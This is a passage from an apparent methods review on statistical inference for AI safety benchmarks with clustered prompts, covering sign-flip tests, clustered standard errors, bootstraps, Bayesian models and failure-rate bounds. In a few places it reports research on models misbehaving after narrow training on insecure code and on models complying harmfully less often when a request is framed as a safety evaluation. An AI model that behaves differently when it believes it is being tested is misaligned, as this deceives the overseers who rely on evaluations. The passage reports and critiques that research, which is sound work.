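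Suppose model A gives one fewer unsafe answer than model B on 90% of templates, but nine more on the other 10%. The average difference is zero. A benchmark of eight random templates has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of including none from the 10% where model A does worse. All eight differences are then −1 and the p-value is 2/256, so we would wrongly conclude that model A is safer. With 25 templates, the false positive rate falls to about 7%.

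*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models that edit code, confuses the two conditions. It describes symmetry as a consequence of its null hypothesis, but that hypothesis concerns the mean difference over a population of tasks, which can be zero without symmetry. The study also repeats each test with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks and so reduces the influence of large ones. The signed-rank test also assumes symmetry, so agreement between the tests does not check that assumption.

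Symmetry matters less when there are many clusters. Reversing signs leaves every squared cluster total unchanged, so the flipped totals have about the right variance if the true average is zero. The observed and flipped totals also become approximately normal. More generally, Ritzwoller and colleagues note that a test that is exact for a narrow hypothesis is often approximately valid for a broader one.

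### Approximate symmetry with few large clusters

An evaluator with few clusters may still be able to rely on symmetry if each cluster is large. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2016), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, hold the number of clusters q fixed while the number of observations in each grows. Let θ̂ⱼ be the estimate from cluster j and θ₀ the value under the null hypothesis. They require that the scaled errors

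√n(θ̂₁ − θ₀), …, √n(θ̂_q − θ₀)

become approximately independent and normal around zero. A normal distribution around zero is symmetric, so the sign-flip test's error rate approaches its nominal level without any increase in the number of clusters. Normality itself isn't necessary, as long as the limiting distributions are independent and symmetric. Dependence within clusters is allowed, and so is some dependence between them if it disappears from the limit.

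This result applies to a benchmark with, say, eight authors who each wrote 50 templates. If the models are equally safe on every author's templates in the long run, each author's average difference over 50 templates should be roughly normally distributed around zero, even if the differences on single templates are lopsided.

The result is less useful when each cluster is a single template with its own true difference. A thousand fillings per template would measure each difference very precisely, but would not make the distribution of differences across templates more symmetric. In the example where model A does slightly better on nine templates in ten and much worse on the tenth, the estimates would approach −1 and +9. The approximation requires either that every template has the same true difference under the null hypothesis or that the true differences are distributed symmetrically across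 templates.

### Unequal clusters

Flipping signs does not require clusters to have the same variance, because every total keeps its size and stays with its own cluster. By contrast, shuffling two authors' names among their templates in the previous section could be invalid because one author's results varied more.

Canay and colleagues checked this with 8 or 16 normally distributed cluster estimates, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5. When the null hypothesis was true, the sign-flip test rejected it 5% of the time in every case, within simulation error. They used a version of the test that decides ties at random to reach exactly 5%. An ordinary t-test on the cluster estimates was also valid, but when the standard deviations differed, its error rate could be well below 5%, which makes it less likely to detect small differences.

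When clusters differ in size, an evaluator who cares about the typical prompt should weight prompts equally and flip the cluster totals, while one who cares about the typical template should weight templates equally and flip the cluster averages.

A very large cluster can also dominate the test. If its total is larger than all the other totals combined, the overall total always has the same sign as that cluster's total. The p-value then depends only on how strongly the other clusters favor the same model, and increasing the large cluster's total further doesn't change it.

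Some evaluators use regression to adjust a comparison for features such as prompt length. They then flip the signs of residuals, which only estimate the true errors, so the test is generally no longer exact. Toulis proves that it remains exact if the errors have the required symmetry and each cluster has the same pattern of covariates as the whole data set, apart from its size. For example, if the regression adjusts for whether prompts are long or short, every template must have the same share of long prompts to meet the covariate condition. A plain average has no covariates to balance, so unequal cluster sizes alone don't make the test inexact.

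### FDE-Bench

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the cluster test to AI agents. Each of its 136 tasks requires an agent to turn application code into a running system, for example by writing configuration files or repairing a broken deployment. The benchmark rebuilds the submitted system in a clean environment and checks that it works. The tasks fall into 14 scenario families of 3 to 18 tasks each, and each of seven models attempted every task once.

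Ding and colleagues flip the sign of a whole family's difference because tasks in a family share structure. With 14 families there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough to try them all. Results for two pairs of models were as follows:

| Comparison | Success rates | Gap in tasks | Patterns at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 75.0% and 52.9% | 30 | 24 | 0.0015 |
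| Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 | 75.0% and 72.8% | 3 | 9,728 | 0.59 |

The breakdown by type of task helps explain the difference. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved more tasks than Flash-Lite in all four broad groups: 12 more in containerization, 5 in orchestration, 11 in health monitoring and 2 in tasks that combined all three. Compared with Claude-Sonnet-5, it solved 2 fewer in containerization and 2, 1 and 2 more in the other groups.

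Seven models make 21 pairs, and testing them all could produce some small p-values by chance. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0015 by 21, a simple and cautious correction, gives about 0.03, so the lead over Flash-Lite would remain significant at the 5% level even if an evaluator had tested every pair.

The result is evidence about new families only if the 14 families resemble a sample from a wider population and the differences between the two models within each family are roughly symmetric under the null hypothesis. The designers chose the families to cover particular kinds of deployment work. The paper's confidence intervals for each model's success rate treat the 136 tasks as independent, unlike the comparisons between models.

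### Shuffling items hides clustering

A false positive rate measured on rearranged data is informative only if the rearrangement keeps the dependence that could make the statistical test fail. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared up to 15 language models on four multiple-choice benchmarks with 2,365 questions each. Their method builds confidence intervals for every pair of models, with and without solved examples in the prompt, and aims for at most a 5% chance of finding any false difference on a benchmark.

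To check this rate, Li and Ni shuffled the models' labels within each question, which removes any real difference between the models. They did this 200 times for each test. At least one pair was falsely resolved, meaning that an interval excluded zero, this often:

| Test | False resolutions |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 6.0% |
| MMLU | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 5.0% |

These rates have standard errors of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so they are consistent with 5%. But the method assumes that questions are independent, and the shuffle makes the differences behave as though they were independent. It removes any advantage a model has on a whole subject, such as law, so an interval that ignores subjects passes the check.

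In the eight-template example, which has 16 disagreements, the item-level test reports a difference at the 5% level when the total is at least 10 from zero. This happens in 2% of the patterns when the evaluator creates null data by flipping single items, but in 30 of 64 patterns, or 47%, when the evaluator flips whole templates. Flipping whole templates preserves the dependence within templates, whereas flipping single items removes it, so the 2% figure is misleading.

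Li and Ni found something similar with another method, which averages results with and without solved examples before comparing the models. In simulations where all models were equally good, it falsely detected a difference on 4.3% of benchmarks. They then compared each model with itself, using half of a set of prompt wordings and answer orders for one side and the other half for the other side. The method produced a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons. Prompt wording can affect many questions at once, and adding more questions doesn't average out that effect.

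### Measured false positive rates

No published study appears to have measured the false positive rate of cluster sign-flipping on a safety benchmark. The closest evidence comes from market research with AI models. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked models to play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes and say whether they would buy a product. Each shopper saw the same product described in several wordings.

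Helm and Priebe created a null comparison by splitting 50 descriptions of sneakers into two halves and treating the halves as different messages. Any reported preference between the halves was a false positive about the product. They compared an ordinary sign test, which treats each shopper as independent, with a test that flips the sign of each wording's average difference over all shoppers. The wording is the cluster because an unusual phrase can influence every shopper in the same direction.

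With 50 shoppers, ten wordings per message and five answers to each question, the sign test gave false positives 31% to 71% of the time for the nine models whose answers varied. Flipping whole wordings gave 2% to 8%. Each rate comes from 200 samples, so an observed rate anywhere from about 2% to 8% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. (A tenth model always said yes, so neither test ever reported a preference.)

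Adding shoppers made the ordinary sign test worse. For the smallest Mistral model, with ten wordings and five answers each, its false positive rate rose from 21% with 10 shoppers to 56% with 50. The extra shoppers reduced the effect of random variation between individuals, but they all saw the same wordings, so the test became more sensitive to accidental differences between the two sets of phrases. The test that swaps labels for whole wordings had a false positive rate of 5% with either number of shoppers.

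Helm and Priebe state that their test has an error rate of exactly 5% for any number of wordings. This is too strong for the version they describe, since the smallest possible exact p-value with five wordings is 2/32, or about 0.06. The results with ten wordings avoid this problem and are good evidence that flipping clusters can work on language-model data. However, both halves came from one pool of similar sentences, which favours the symmetry the test needs. The differences between two models with different safety training may be much less symmetric.

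Nadaf (2026) uses this method in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of how training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave more broadly. Nadaf treats each prompt, rather than each generated answer, as the unit of analysis. One test examined whether a first training step on insecure code pushes a model towards misaligned answers more than a step on the same code presented as educational. The difference was positive for 69% of 75 prompt clusters, and the sign-flip p-value was about 0.0001, the smallest possible with 10,000 random sign patterns. Clustering by prompt accounts for repeated answers to the same prompt, but not for any similarity between different prompts.

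An evaluator could measure how often the cluster test falsely reports a difference by using a large safety set such as BBQ, which has 325 templates. The evaluator would run two models on every template and subtract their overall average difference from each template's difference, so that the adjusted differences average zero. The evaluator would then repeatedly draw 25 templates with replacement, apply the test to each draw, and count how often it reports a difference. Unlike creating null data by flipping signs at random, this method would preserve any skew in the template differences.

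## Few clusters, unequal clusters and rare failures

Cluster methods treat each template or source as one observation, so a benchmark with thousands of prompts may still be a very small sample. Rare failures make the effective sample even smaller, because a template on which neither model gives an unsafe answer adds nothing to a comparison between them.

### The lowest possible p-value

With G clusters, the cluster sign-flip test compares the observed total with 2^G patterns of signs. Reversing every sign at once gives a total equally far from zero, so at least two patterns are always as extreme as the observed one. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below

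2/2^G

A two-sided test that flips signs by cluster cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five clusters or 0.031 with six, so a 5% test needs at least six clusters, however many prompts each one contains. Toulis analyzed data on 27 medical devices from three manufacturers, where flipping signs by manufacturer cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

Even six clusters provide little power. The smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, and the next is 4/64, or 0.0625, so the test can find a significant difference at the 0.05 level only if all six clusters favour the same model. If model A is less safe than model B on 80% of templates, all six clusters agree about 26% of the time. With a correction for all 21 pairs of seven models, the test needs at least ten clusters to find any significant difference.

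Confidence intervals have the same limit. With five clusters, the test cannot reject any hypothetical difference, so the 95% interval includes every possible value. With six equally weighted clusters, the interval runs from the lowest cluster average to the highest.

Only clusters with a nonzero difference count towards G. If two models tie on 20 of 25 templates, flipping the signs of those 20 changes nothing, and the lowest possible p-value is again 0.0625.

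### Noise in the standard error

The clustered standard error has no such floor, but with few clusters it produces too many false positives. This is partly because the factor (k − 1)/k makes the estimated variance slightly too small. A larger cause is that the standard error is a noisy estimate, while the multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the standard error is known. When the cluster averages happen to lie close together, the standard error is too small and a modest difference looks significant.

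For equal clusters with normally distributed averages, Student's t distribution gives the exact error rate of a nominal 5% test that uses Miller's formula and 1.96:

| Clusters | Actual type I error rate | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |
| 6 | 13% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 25 | 7% | 2.06 |

The simplest correction is to multiply the estimated variance by G/(G − 1) and replace 1.96 with the multiplier in the last column, which comes from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This correction is exact under these conditions. The percentile interval from a cluster bootstrap has the same two faults, because its width reflects the same variance formula and doesn't account for noise in the variance estimate.

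### One very large cluster

Unequal cluster sizes can make the bias much worse. Let w_c be cluster c's share of the items, and suppose that the cluster averages are independent and all have variance τ². The overall score then has variance τ²Σw_c². The clustered formula measures how far each cluster's average lies from the overall score, but a large cluster pulls the overall score towards itself and so looks less unusual than it is. On average, the formula gives the true variance multiplied by

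1 − 2(Σw_c³/Σw_c²) + Σw_c²

If cluster means are independent and have equal variance, the variance estimate for G equal-sized clusters averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance. If one template has 240 items and 24 others have 10 each, that ratio is only 0.30, so the standard error is about 55% of what it should be, even with 25 templates.

The sum Σw_c² also appears in Toulis's theory of sign-flipping in regressions. The test is valid as the number of clusters grows if this sum goes to zero, which roughly means that no cluster dominates. In the example, the sum is 0.26, about the same as for four equal clusters.

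The *jackknife* removes most of this bias. The analyst leaves out each cluster in turn, recomputes the score, adds up the squared changes and multiplies the sum by (G − 1)/G. Leaving out the large template also removes its effect on the overall score, and in the example the average jackknife variance is within 1% of the true variance. But about 95% of that estimate comes from a single squared change, so in any one benchmark it may be far from the true value. If the evaluator wants the rate on a typical template, weighting templates equally avoids the problem.

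*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested an extreme case with 205,566 simulated observations in 50 clusters. The cluster sizes were proportional to the number of companies incorporated in each US state, so Delaware's cluster was far larger than the rest. Earlier studies had found that many methods work poorly in such cases, but new bootstrap methods based on the jackknife worked well.

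### The wild cluster bootstrap

An analyst can estimate the multiplier from the data instead of looking it up. A *bootstrap-t* method recomputes the t statistic in every resample and compares the observed t statistic with those values, which allows for noise in the standard error. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warned that standard tests can reject too often with 5 to 30 clusters. Their cluster bootstrap-t methods brought rejection rates of 10% down to the intended 5%.

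The *wild cluster bootstrap* is a popular method of this kind. It leaves every cluster in place and changes only the signs of the residuals:

1. Fit the regression with the null hypothesis imposed, and record each observation's residual.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster and, on heads, reverse the signs of all its residuals.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to make a new data set.
4. Fit the full regression to the new data and compute the t statistic.
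5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of t statistics at least as far from zero as the observed one.

For a plain difference between two models on equal clusters, this gives the same p-value as the cluster sign-flip test, so it also needs at least six clusters. The guarantee is weaker with covariates. Ritzwoller and colleagues know of only one analysis that covers a small, fixed number of clusters, and it appears to require that the covariates have similar distributions in every cluster.

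Very uneven cluster totals can make the method fail even when there are many clusters. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs is inconsistent when the totals have a finite mean but infinite variance. Totals in a benchmark are always finite, but a few enormous clusters among many small ones could cause similar problems.

Toulis compared clustered standard errors with a close relative of the wild cluster bootstrap, which flips the signs of whole clusters of residuals. Each simulated data set had 30 observations per cluster, and the test was whether a predictor with no effect appeared to have one. In the even setting, the predictor was normally distributed and the noise was constant. In the uneven setting, the predictor was skewed and the noise grew with it, so a few clusters had a large influence on the result. A nominal 5% test rejected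 this often:

| Clusters | Even: clustered SE | Even: sign-flipping | Uneven: clustered SE | Uneven: sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 5.3% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| 15 | 8.1% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

Doubling the number of clusters barely improved the clustered standard errors when the clusters were unequal. Sign-flipping did much better, though it is not exact when applied to residuals like these.

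Another repair corrects the bias in the variance estimate and sets the degrees of freedom from the data. Toulis tested one such *bias-reduced* method on a comparison of 3 treated units with 27 untreated ones. With normal errors, a nominal 5% test rejected between 0.2% and 5% of the time, depending on how much the untreated units varied. When the errors were concentrated around two separate values, it rejected up to 25% of the time. Safety scores can have this two-peaked distribution if a model refuses nearly every filling of some templates and complies with nearly every filling of others.

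Toulis also built an exact test for this comparison by dividing the units into three groups with one treated unit each and flipping the groups' signs. It rejected close to 5% of the time in every setting. But three groups give only eight sign patterns, so the rejection rate can be exactly 5% only if the decision to reject is partly random. As a result, the test detects an effect at most 20% of the time, however large the effect.

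### No unsafe answers

If a model gives no unsafe answers, every resample contains only zeros. Every bootstrap, whether it draws items or clusters, then returns an interval from 0 to 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard normal-curve interval also has zero width at a rate of 0% or 100%. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal curve.)

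A benchmark can miss every template that causes failures, even when failures are not extremely rare. Suppose 4% of all possible templates can draw an unsafe answer from a model. A benchmark of 25 random templates then has a 0.96²⁵, or 36%, chance of including none of them. In that case every bootstrap resample has a failure rate of zero, so the interval excludes the true rate. The interval's coverage therefore cannot exceed 64%.

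For independent prompts, an exact upper bound is easy to find. The chance of no unsafe answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the rate p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model produces no failures on n independent prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact bound to a benchmark of 520 prompts and gets 0.57%.

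Clustering weakens this evidence. With clusters of 25 prompts and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 520/3.4, or about 153. Using 153 in place of n raises the upper bound to 1.9%.

Kaur warns that this substitution is only a heuristic. The design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an average, not how it changes the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which every cluster has its own unsafe rate and these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With d = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that a cluster of m prompts has no unsafe answers is

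∏ (d(1 − p) + j)/(d + j), for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1

Raising this to the power of the number of clusters gives the chance of a clean sheet, and setting that chance to 5% gives the bound. For 520 prompts in clusters of 25, the two approaches compare as follows:

| ρ | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.01 | 0.71% | 0.64% |
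| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |

At ρ = 0.1 the heuristic is too cautious, but the beta distribution is also an assumption. With the same ρ but other distributions of unsafe rates across clusters, the bound can range from about 0.6% to 1.6%. The bound is highest when most clusters have a rate of zero and the rest share one higher rate.

If a test finds no failures, the evaluator cannot use its results to tell which row of the table applies. The analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ becomes 0/0, because the results do not vary between or within clusters. The evaluator has to get ρ from another source, such as earlier models' results on the same prompts, and should report the value behind the bound. Without any assumption about ρ, the only safe bound in this example is 13%, which comes from counting each cluster as one observation.

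The choice of unit also matters when failures are rare. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users encounter.

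### A disputed result from 20 requests

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, May 2026) shows how few clusters and rare failures can together make a p-value unreliable. Burnat and Davidson tested whether models respond differently when a prompt presents a request as part of a safety evaluation, as a live user's message or on its own. One analysis covered 20 requests and two versions of OLMo-3: the base model and a version further trained to follow instructions. Each request had two wordings and three framings, and each model responded seven times to every combination, giving 84 responses per request and 1,680 in total.

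Burnat and Davidson tested whether the further training had changed the effect of evaluation framing on harmful compliance. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by request gave a coefficient of −0.99, with p = 0.025. They then ran a cluster bootstrap-t, redrawing the 20 requests 1,000 times, and got p = 0.18.

They rely on the first figure because 99.5% of the resamples gave a negative coefficient and because some resamples contained so few harmful answers that the standard error became unstable. The regression failed completely in 26 resamples, which they excluded. They had also chosen this regression coefficient as their test statistic in advance, so they did not pick the method after seeing which p-value was lower.

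These reasons do not justify preferring 0.025. The bootstrap may well be unreliable here, but the p-value of 0.025 depends on a normal approximation that the same lack of harmful answers undermines. Only 8 of the 20 requests drew any harmful answers from the instruction-trained model, and one request accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers. Using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom instead of the normal curve would raise the p-value to about 0.04, even without allowing for this concentration.

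The instability that Burnat and Davidson describe does not clearly explain the higher p-value either. They note that a quarter of the resamples had standard errors above 0.73, compared with 0.44 in the original data. A larger standard error brings each resample's t statistic closer to zero, which would lower the bootstrap p-value. Only standard errors that are too small could raise it. The agreement in sign is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the resamples all redraw the same 20 requests, and with few clusters such redraws vary too little. The evidence for this effect therefore seems inconclusive.

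A simpler comparison from the same study is better supported. The instruction-trained model complied harmfully in 3.6% of generations under evaluation framing and 7.1% under deployment framing. Six requests had a lower rate under evaluation framing, none had a higher rate and 14 tied. Burnat and Davidson report p = 0.024 from a paired signed-rank test. But with six nonzero differences, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/64, or 0.031, so their figure presumably comes from a normal approximation. The exact value is still below 0.05, but it would not be significant after a correction for the study's two primary outcomes, refusal and harmful compliance.

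Burnat and Davidson also fitted a Bayesian model to the first comparison, which gave a 95% interval of −1.80 to −0.51 for the coefficient. The model allows each request its own overall rate of harmful compliance but assumes that framing has the same effect on every request. If the effect varies between requests, the interval is too narrow. They also say that their approximation understates uncertainty in small samples, and they leave a full computation to future work.

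### Sharing information between clusters

The main alternative to resampling is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. It treats the clusters' rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates this distribution together with the rates. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. The analyst then updates the prior with the results to get a *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability.

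Bowyer and colleagues propose this model for yes-or-no results in clusters:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1) and d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) for each cluster t

y_it ~ Bernoulli(θ_t) for each item i in cluster t

Here θ is the overall rate, and its prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each cluster has its own rate θ_t, and each item's result y_it is 1 with that probability. The parameter d controls how similar the clusters' rates are. It is the same d as in the beta-binomial bound, so ρ = 1/(d + 1).

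The model shares information by pulling each cluster's estimate towards the overall rate. For given θ and d, the estimate for a cluster with Y_t unsafe answers out of N_t is

(dθ + Y_t)/(d + N_t)

With ρ = 0.2, d is 4. At an overall rate of 10%, a template with 8 unsafe answers out of 20 has an estimated rate of 35% instead of 40%, while one with 1 unsafe answer out of 2 has an estimated rate of 23% instead of 50%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It changes the estimates for small clusters most because those clusters contain the least information.

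Bowyer and colleagues compute the interval for θ by sampling:

1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of unsafe answers in every cluster.
3. Redraw the values of θ in proportion to these weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% credible interval.

A Bayesian model that accounts for clusters never gives an interval of zero width, even with no unsafe answers. In simulations with 3 to 100 items, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely when samples were small.

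That success is weaker evidence than it appears because the simulated data came from the same model and priors as the analysis, and in that situation a correctly computed credible interval always has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which models performed better or worse than the prior suggests. Coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal-curve methods. This result is more useful, although matching those methods is a lower standard than having the right coverage.

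HiBayES (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) extends partial pooling to evaluations with several levels, such as prompts within tasks and tasks within domains. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as using multilevel regression models for counts, with priors designed to carry little information.

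### Coverage when the target is new items

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a similar model in a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The package stops an evaluation once its credible interval is narrow enough. For yes-or-no results, each test item is a cluster of repeated runs, and its success rate θᵢ follows

logit(θᵢ) = μ + σzᵢ, with zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1)

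The logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), converts a rate θ between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value. The priors are Normal(0, 1.5) for μ, the typical level, and Exponential(1) for σ, the variation between items.

Pilditch simulated 20, 50 or 100 items with ten runs each. Nominal 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time, even when that rate was away from 0% and 100%. When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it.

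A mismatch of targets explains the 80% coverage better than small samples, the cause Pilditch gives. The package's interval is for the average success rate of the items in the benchmark, but the simulation checked it against the rate in the population the items came from. With ten runs per item and the simulation's ρ of 1/11, the choice of items and the randomness of the runs contribute equal variance. Leaving out the choice of items therefore makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √2, which predicts coverage of about 82%.

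A Bayesian analysis therefore does not automatically account for new templates. To estimate the rate on new templates, an evaluator needs the posterior for the mean of the distribution that generates them, not for the average of the templates in the benchmark.

### When the prior decides the answer

With few clusters, the data contain little information about how clusters differ, so the results depend heavily on the prior. The model produces an interval even with a single cluster, but the part that reflects variation between clusters then comes entirely from the prior.

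Priors that look neutral can contain strong assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for θ, but their prior for d gives only a 1.8% chance that ρ is below 0.2 and about a 0.01% chance that it is below 0.1. Items from the same source are often less alike than that. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, ρ was about 0.03. Pilditch's prior for μ gives only about a 0.1% chance that the typical success rate is below 1%, which would be an odd assumption for a test of rare unsafe answers.

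For 520 prompts in clusters of 25 with no unsafe responses, Bowyer and colleagues' priors put 95% of the posterior probability for the unsafe rate below roughly 8%. The beta-binomial bound with ρ fixed at 0.1 was 1.2%. Both results use the same data, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the analyst assumes about ρ.

One response is to report results for a range of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compute the posterior for each prior in a plausible set, and an evaluator could do the same for ρ. If the unsafe rate stays below an acceptable limit under every plausible prior, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of prior. Otherwise, more fillings of the same templates will help little, and the evaluator needs more templates or evidence about ρ from other models.

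## When the clusters are only partly known or overlap

Every method so far requires knowing which items belong together, but a published test set may come without a record of which prompts share a template or source. Evaluators then have to guess the blocks or infer them from the prompts.

### What wrong blocks cost

Suppose an evaluator cannot see the 25 templates of the running example and splits each one into four blocks of five fillings. Block methods count only the correlation between items in the same block, so they estimate a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 when the true value is 4.8. The standard error is then only 61% of its correct size, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive with probability

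2Φ(−1.96 × √(1.8/4.8)) ≈ 0.23

In general, the estimated design effect is about 1 plus ρ times the average number of other items from the same template in an item's block. This gives the following large-sample error rates:

| Blocks | Estimated design effect | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 single prompts | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 blocks of 5 from one template | 1.8 | 23% |
| 50 blocks of 10 from one template | 2.8 | 13% |
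| 25 blocks of 20, one prompt in five misplaced | 3.4 | 10% |
| 25 whole templates | 4.8 | 5% |
| 25 blocks of 20 random prompts | 1.0 | 37% |

Blocks of the right size with the wrong members are no better than single prompts.

Blocks that are too coarse do less harm. If the evaluator merges the 25 templates into five groups of five, the estimated variance is still right on average, because merging independent templates only adds noise to the estimate. But the multiplier rises from 2.06 to 2.78, which makes the interval about 28% wider on average, and with only five groups, the cluster sign-flip test cannot reach the 5% level.

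### Clustering by a known distance

On a map, an analyst may not know the clusters but does know how far apart the observations are. Cao, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters*, use those distances to form clusters and let the data decide how many to use:

1. For each number of clusters k from 2 to a small maximum, such as 8, pick k observations as centres and assign every other observation to its nearest centre. Swap centres for other observations as long as this reduces the sum of squared distances.
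2. Fit a simple model in which correlation fades with distance, and simulate many data sets from it.
3. On the simulated data, measure the type I error rate and power of the test for every k and for a range of p-value thresholds up to 0.05.
4. Choose the k and the threshold that give the most power while keeping the error rate at 5% or less, and apply them to the real data.

The test itself can be an ordinary t-test on the cluster estimates, the sign-flip test of Canay and colleagues or a test based on clustered standard errors. Cao and colleagues compared all three on simulated data for 205 districts of Afghanistan, each observed in two rounds of an election. In half the simulations the fitted model of correlation had the right form, and in the other half it did not. For an ordinary regression, nominal 5% tests rejected a true null hypothesis this often:

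| Method | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Districts as clusters, usual threshold | 57.7% | 63.9% |
| Districts as clusters, threshold from the fitted model | 4.7% | 35.9% |
| Learned clusters, clustered standard error | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Learned clusters, t-test | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Learned clusters, sign-flip test | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Adjusting the threshold corrected the results for fine clusters only when the model was right. Large clusters did not need the right model, because little correlation crosses their boundaries. In a harder regression problem with the wrong model, the clustered standard error had an error rate of 8.3%, while the t-test and the sign-flip test stayed below 5%. Cao and colleagues prove that these two tests work with learned clusters in large samples. They have no such proof for clustered standard errors and don't recommend them here.

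The sign-flip test with learned clusters gives much wider intervals. In real data on whether insurgent attacks reduced voter turnout, clustering by district gave a 95% interval of −0.265 to −0.025. The sign-flip test with six learned clusters gave −1.497 to 0.084, so the effect was no longer significant.

For a benchmark, the distance would have to be computed from the prompts, for example from how similar their wording is. The theory assumes that correlation becomes negligible at long distances and that observations are spread fairly evenly. Prompts made from the same template are not spread evenly, because they form a tight clump with empty space around it. An algorithm should find these clumps easily, but a benchmark with 25 of them would lose a lot of statistical power if it used only eight clusters.

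### Inferring blocks of speech

In *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, Liu and Peng (2022) returned to the speech-recognition problem from their earlier work on the blockwise bootstrap. They thought treating all of a speaker's utterances as one block seemed subjective, so they inferred smaller blocks from what the speaker said. To do this, they used an *embedding* of each transcript, a list of 768 numbers that a language model produces to represent the text's meaning.

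The method treats each utterance as a random variable and the 768 numbers as repeated observations of it. The *graphical lasso* then estimates which pairs of utterances remain related after accounting for all the others, and sets weak relationships to zero. Utterances linked directly or through a chain of others form a block, and the bootstrap draws whole blocks.

Liu and Peng applied this within each speaker on two LibriSpeech test sets. The harder set has 2,939 utterances, which the method divided into 912 blocks. For a system with a word error rate of 10.10%, the 95% intervals were:

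| Unit | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | 9.66–10.53% | 0.87 points |
| Inferred block | 8.79–11.65% | 2.86 points |
| Speaker | 8.40–12.20% | 3.80 points |

The blocks average about three utterances, so resampling them is unlikely to more than triple the interval's width unless some blocks are far larger than average. It is plausible that some are, because chains of weak links can join many utterances.

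Liu and Peng consider the inferred blocks a sound compromise and suggest that the speaker-level interval may be conservative, but they did not measure coverage, and the interval widths suggest instead that the inferred blocks give intervals that are too narrow. If the inferred blocks were independent, merging them into speakers would leave the estimated variance about the same on average. Instead, it rose by 77% on this set and by about half on the easier one. Some of the increase may be chance, because there are few speakers (40 in the easier set). The more likely explanation is that a speaker's accent or microphone affects recognition whatever the topic, and embeddings of the transcript contain no information about either.

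Their proof that the variance estimate converges to the right value has the same gap. They show that the graphical lasso can recover blocks in the embeddings under certain conditions, but they assume that recognition errors follow the same blocks.

### Clustering prompt embeddings

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, apply a related idea to safety tests. The team, at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, first checked whether prompts cluster by meaning. The *Hopkins statistic* compares two kinds of distance, from random points in the embedding space to the nearest prompt (u) and from sampled prompts to their nearest neighbour (w):

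H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

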